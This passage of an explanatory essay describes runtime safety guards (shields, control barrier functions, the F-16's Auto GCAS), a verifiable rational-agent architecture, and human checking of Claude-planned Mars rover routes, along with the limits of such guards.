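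The shield then blocks any action that leads to a marked state. At speed 2 with four free cells, speeding up to 3 would leave only one free cell, so the shield blocks it. The policy can still stay at 2 or slow to 1, and a shield therefore doesn't need a separate backup controller. Developers can also use the shield during training, so that the policy learns by trial and error without crashing.

A shield needs a model of what each action could lead to, though not of how likely or how useful each result is. The tables grow quickly with the number of quantities, and robot arms move continuously, so researchers often use control barrier functions instead, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. A barrier function h is positive wherever the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the surface of an obstacle. The guard enforces the condition

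rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is simply the distance to an obstacle and α is 2 per second. At 10 cm, the arm may approach at up to 20 cm/s, and at 1 cm at up to 2 cm/s, so it never arrives. If the policy requests 50 cm/s towards the obstacle from 10 cm away, the guard reduces this to 20 cm/s but leaves any sideways motion alone, because it chooses the permitted motion closest to the requested one.

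### Guards for robot arms in 2026

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds such a guard to the robot policy π0.5 without retraining it. The guard maps the occupied space from sensor data, computes a barrier function from the map, and protects the whole arm and any object the arm is holding. The paper compares this guard with VLSA, a guard from December 2025 that draws an ellipsoid around the most likely obstacle and protects only the end of the arm. The table shows the results, in percent, of 1,600 simulated attempts per method.

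| Method | Task completed | No collision | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1 | 23.1 | 18.3 |
| VLSA | 68.1 | 73.0 | 54.4 |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 52.2 | 76.7 | 38.0 |
| VLPSA | 55.5 | 91.2 | 52.1 |

Both guards made π0.5 much safer and helped it complete more tasks, since a collision often ruins the task. Per 100 attempts, VLPSA completed 12.6 fewer tasks than VLSA but had 18.2 fewer collisions. VLPSA is therefore the better choice if a collision is at least 0.7 times as bad as a failed task, which it surely is near people.

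The theory guarantees that no collisions will occur, but 8.8% of attempts with VLPSA had one. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons. The sensors never detected some obstacles, and some objects slipped in the gripper after the guard had recorded their position. The simulator also registers contact slightly outside an object's visible surface, which disturbs the arm so it no longer follows the guard's commands accurately. The first two problems would also happen on a real robot, where perception is harder than in the simulation, in which the researchers supplied the correct identity of each obstacle.

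When the tasks varied in which object the arm had to pick up, the guard reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, although it raised the rate of completion without a collision from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some failures occurred because the policy, π0.5, kept trying to pick up an object that the guard blocked it from touching, and the guard had no way to redirect it to another object.

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested the guard on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The policy chose new movements 10 times a second, while the guard corrected them 150 times a second. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and it avoided them every time. This shows that the method can run fast enough on real hardware, but the test was far too small to estimate a failure rate. The researchers acknowledge that an obstacle could move too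 fast for the map to keep up, or for the arm to get out of the way within its speed limits.

A guard can also cause failures by pushing the arm into positions outside the policy's training data. One remedy is a guard that can only slow the arm along its planned path, but then the arm can't go around an obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead trains the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that the policy can continue after the guard has moved the arm. This requires more demonstrations for each task, so adding a guard may create more task-specific engineering for the policy as well.

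### Verifying the part that decides

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues at the University of Liverpool give the important decisions to a component that they can verify, instead of surrounding an opaque controller with a guard. *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, describes a design in which a "rational agent" makes decisions such as where to go, when to recharge and what to do in an emergency. Neural networks and feedback controllers recognise objects and carry out the movements.

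The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Another component turns sensor data into simple facts like "too close", and the agent selects a matching plan from a library. Because the number of facts is limited, a model checker can explore everything the agent might do. Ten yes-or-no beliefs, for example, have only 1,024 combinations, while the number of possible camera images is practically unlimited.

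Engineers may want to prove that a vehicle never starts to leave a convoy until the convoy's leader has agreed. They can prove that the agent controlling the vehicle never gives the order to leave unless it believes the leader has agreed. They can't prove in the same way that this belief is true, because that depends on radios and other software. They must test those parts, and the proof's usefulness depends on how accurate the agent's information is.

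Dennis and colleagues have applied the design to satellites, road convoys, unmanned aircraft and nuclear decommissioning. In the nuclear project, the agent also had to keep a robot working after a fault. In one example, an arm repeatedly fails to grasp an object, and the agent concludes that a camera is the most likely cause. It then switches to two less precise cameras, records that the robot's vision is less accurate, and checks whether its plans are still feasible. The researchers did not aim for verification in this project, so the project doesn't show that they could verify an agent while it reorganised the rest of the system.

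The design is domain-independent in much the same way as Remote Agent. In *Reconfigurable Autonomy*, Dennis (2018) expects only the agent and its knowledge base to stay the same across applications, each of which needs its own control systems and advisory software. People also write many of the plans. The agent has no built-in way to learn from experience, although it can call on other components that learn. This makes it easier to verify than AERA, but people have to foresee more of the decisions.

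### The F-16's ground collision guard

Military aircraft have used a runtime guard for over a decade. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness or become disoriented during hard turns and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control at the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity).

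The decision resembles the braking example. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s would follow an arc with a radius of about 1,000 m during such a pull-up and lose about 300 m of height before levelling out. If the aircraft first needed one second to roll upright, it would lose another 140 m. The guard would therefore have to act at least 440 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its predicted path.

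The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and it had saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and gave the same figures as minimums in a December 2026 announcement covered by JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the guard works, but confirming the 98% would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

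Its engineers relied heavily on tests. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 project, after which engineers adjusted the predicted paths and height margins. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots can override the system, and they would presumably do so more often if it kept interrupting safe low flights.

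This record comes from guarding human pilots, not learned policies. The same reasoning applies to both, because nobody can verify a pilot either, but a policy might reach dangerous situations much more often. A guard that works 98% of the time lets through one crash in 50 dangerous dives, which is a great improvement if dives are rare but not if a faulty policy causes one on every flight.

Moving the guard to another aircraft also takes work. Taiwan asked the United States for Auto GCAS after a fatal crash in 2018, but its F-16s still lacked the system when another crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that the guard needs digital flight controls, and Taiwan's jets are an older version with analogue ones. A former instructor pilot warned against blaming the crash on the delay, because the guard depends on data from the mission computer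 and can't act if that computer fails. The US Navy will start installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

### Checking a route before the rover drives it

When there is enough time, people can check a whole plan before a machine carries it out. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. It drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, which operates the rover.

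Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, where the rover receives new instructions. For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars.

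JPL says the route was created without input from human planners and doesn't mention any changes to it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely. Both accounts can be true if people only adjusted a route that Claude had already drawn, but the only description of the changes comes from Anthropic, which made Claude.

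JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover evaluating several possible paths from moment to moment on the second drive, so software built for the rover stood between the general model's route and the wheels. JPL's engineers had also given Claude data and experience from years of driving, and they already had the replica. They estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but that saving depends on a great deal of earlier task-specific engineering.

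Two successful drives are little evidence of how often Claude's routes would be safe without these checks. This matters less with the checks in place, because when the engineers catch a bad route, they lose planning time rather than a rover. The approach only works for jobs that can wait for approval, which rules out a vehicle that needs a decision every 0.2 seconds.

### What a guard needs from its domain

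A guard moves some of the task-specific engineering out of the controller without removing it. Someone still has to define the limit, choose sensors that can detect when it is close, and supply a backup or a model of which actions are safe. A guard built on a terrain map and a 5g pull-up would not work in a kitchen. Even within aviation, NASA describes a related ground collision system that can serve many kinds of aircraft but needs data on how each type manoeuvres. A general controller may therefore need little new work in a new domain but still require a completely new guard.

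The main attraction of guards is that specifying one takes much less work than specifying the whole task. Engineers can state that a robot must not hit anyone without specifying what a tidy playroom looks like. However, even a simple limit can depend on the task. Wilkinson and colleagues' arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so their system identifies the objects named in the task and removes them from the map of obstacles. If it misidentified a person's hand as the banana, the guard would no longer prevent the arm from hitting the hand.

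A guard also covers only the properties that engineers have specified. A robot arm that never hits anything may still crush a banana, pour coffee on a laptop or put medicine in the wrong drawer. Engineers can add more limits, but these may conflict. A car that brakes for an obstacle may be hit from behind, and a guard that must prevent both collisions may have no safe action to choose. An arm that never moves would satisfy the collision limit, so engineers also need to test separately whether the controller still does its job with the guard in place.

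The hardest requirement to meet is often a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, and Remote Agent's operators could shut it down with one command because Deep Space 1 could coast safely. Sha's examples include a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery, which can safely withhold another dose. Stopping a ventilator, however, could kill the patient. Stopping also can't rescue a Mars rover that is already stuck, as Spirit was in a sand trap in 2009.

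Office work has similar problems. If a guard halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new system, some records may be in both systems and others in neither. Database software can avoid this by treating a group of changes as one transaction, which it either completes or undoes entirely. Engineers could let an agent work freely inside such transactions and require a person's approval before any irreversible step. But they would have to decide for each job which steps are irreversible, and some jobs, such as negotiating with a supplier by email, consist almost entirely of such steps.
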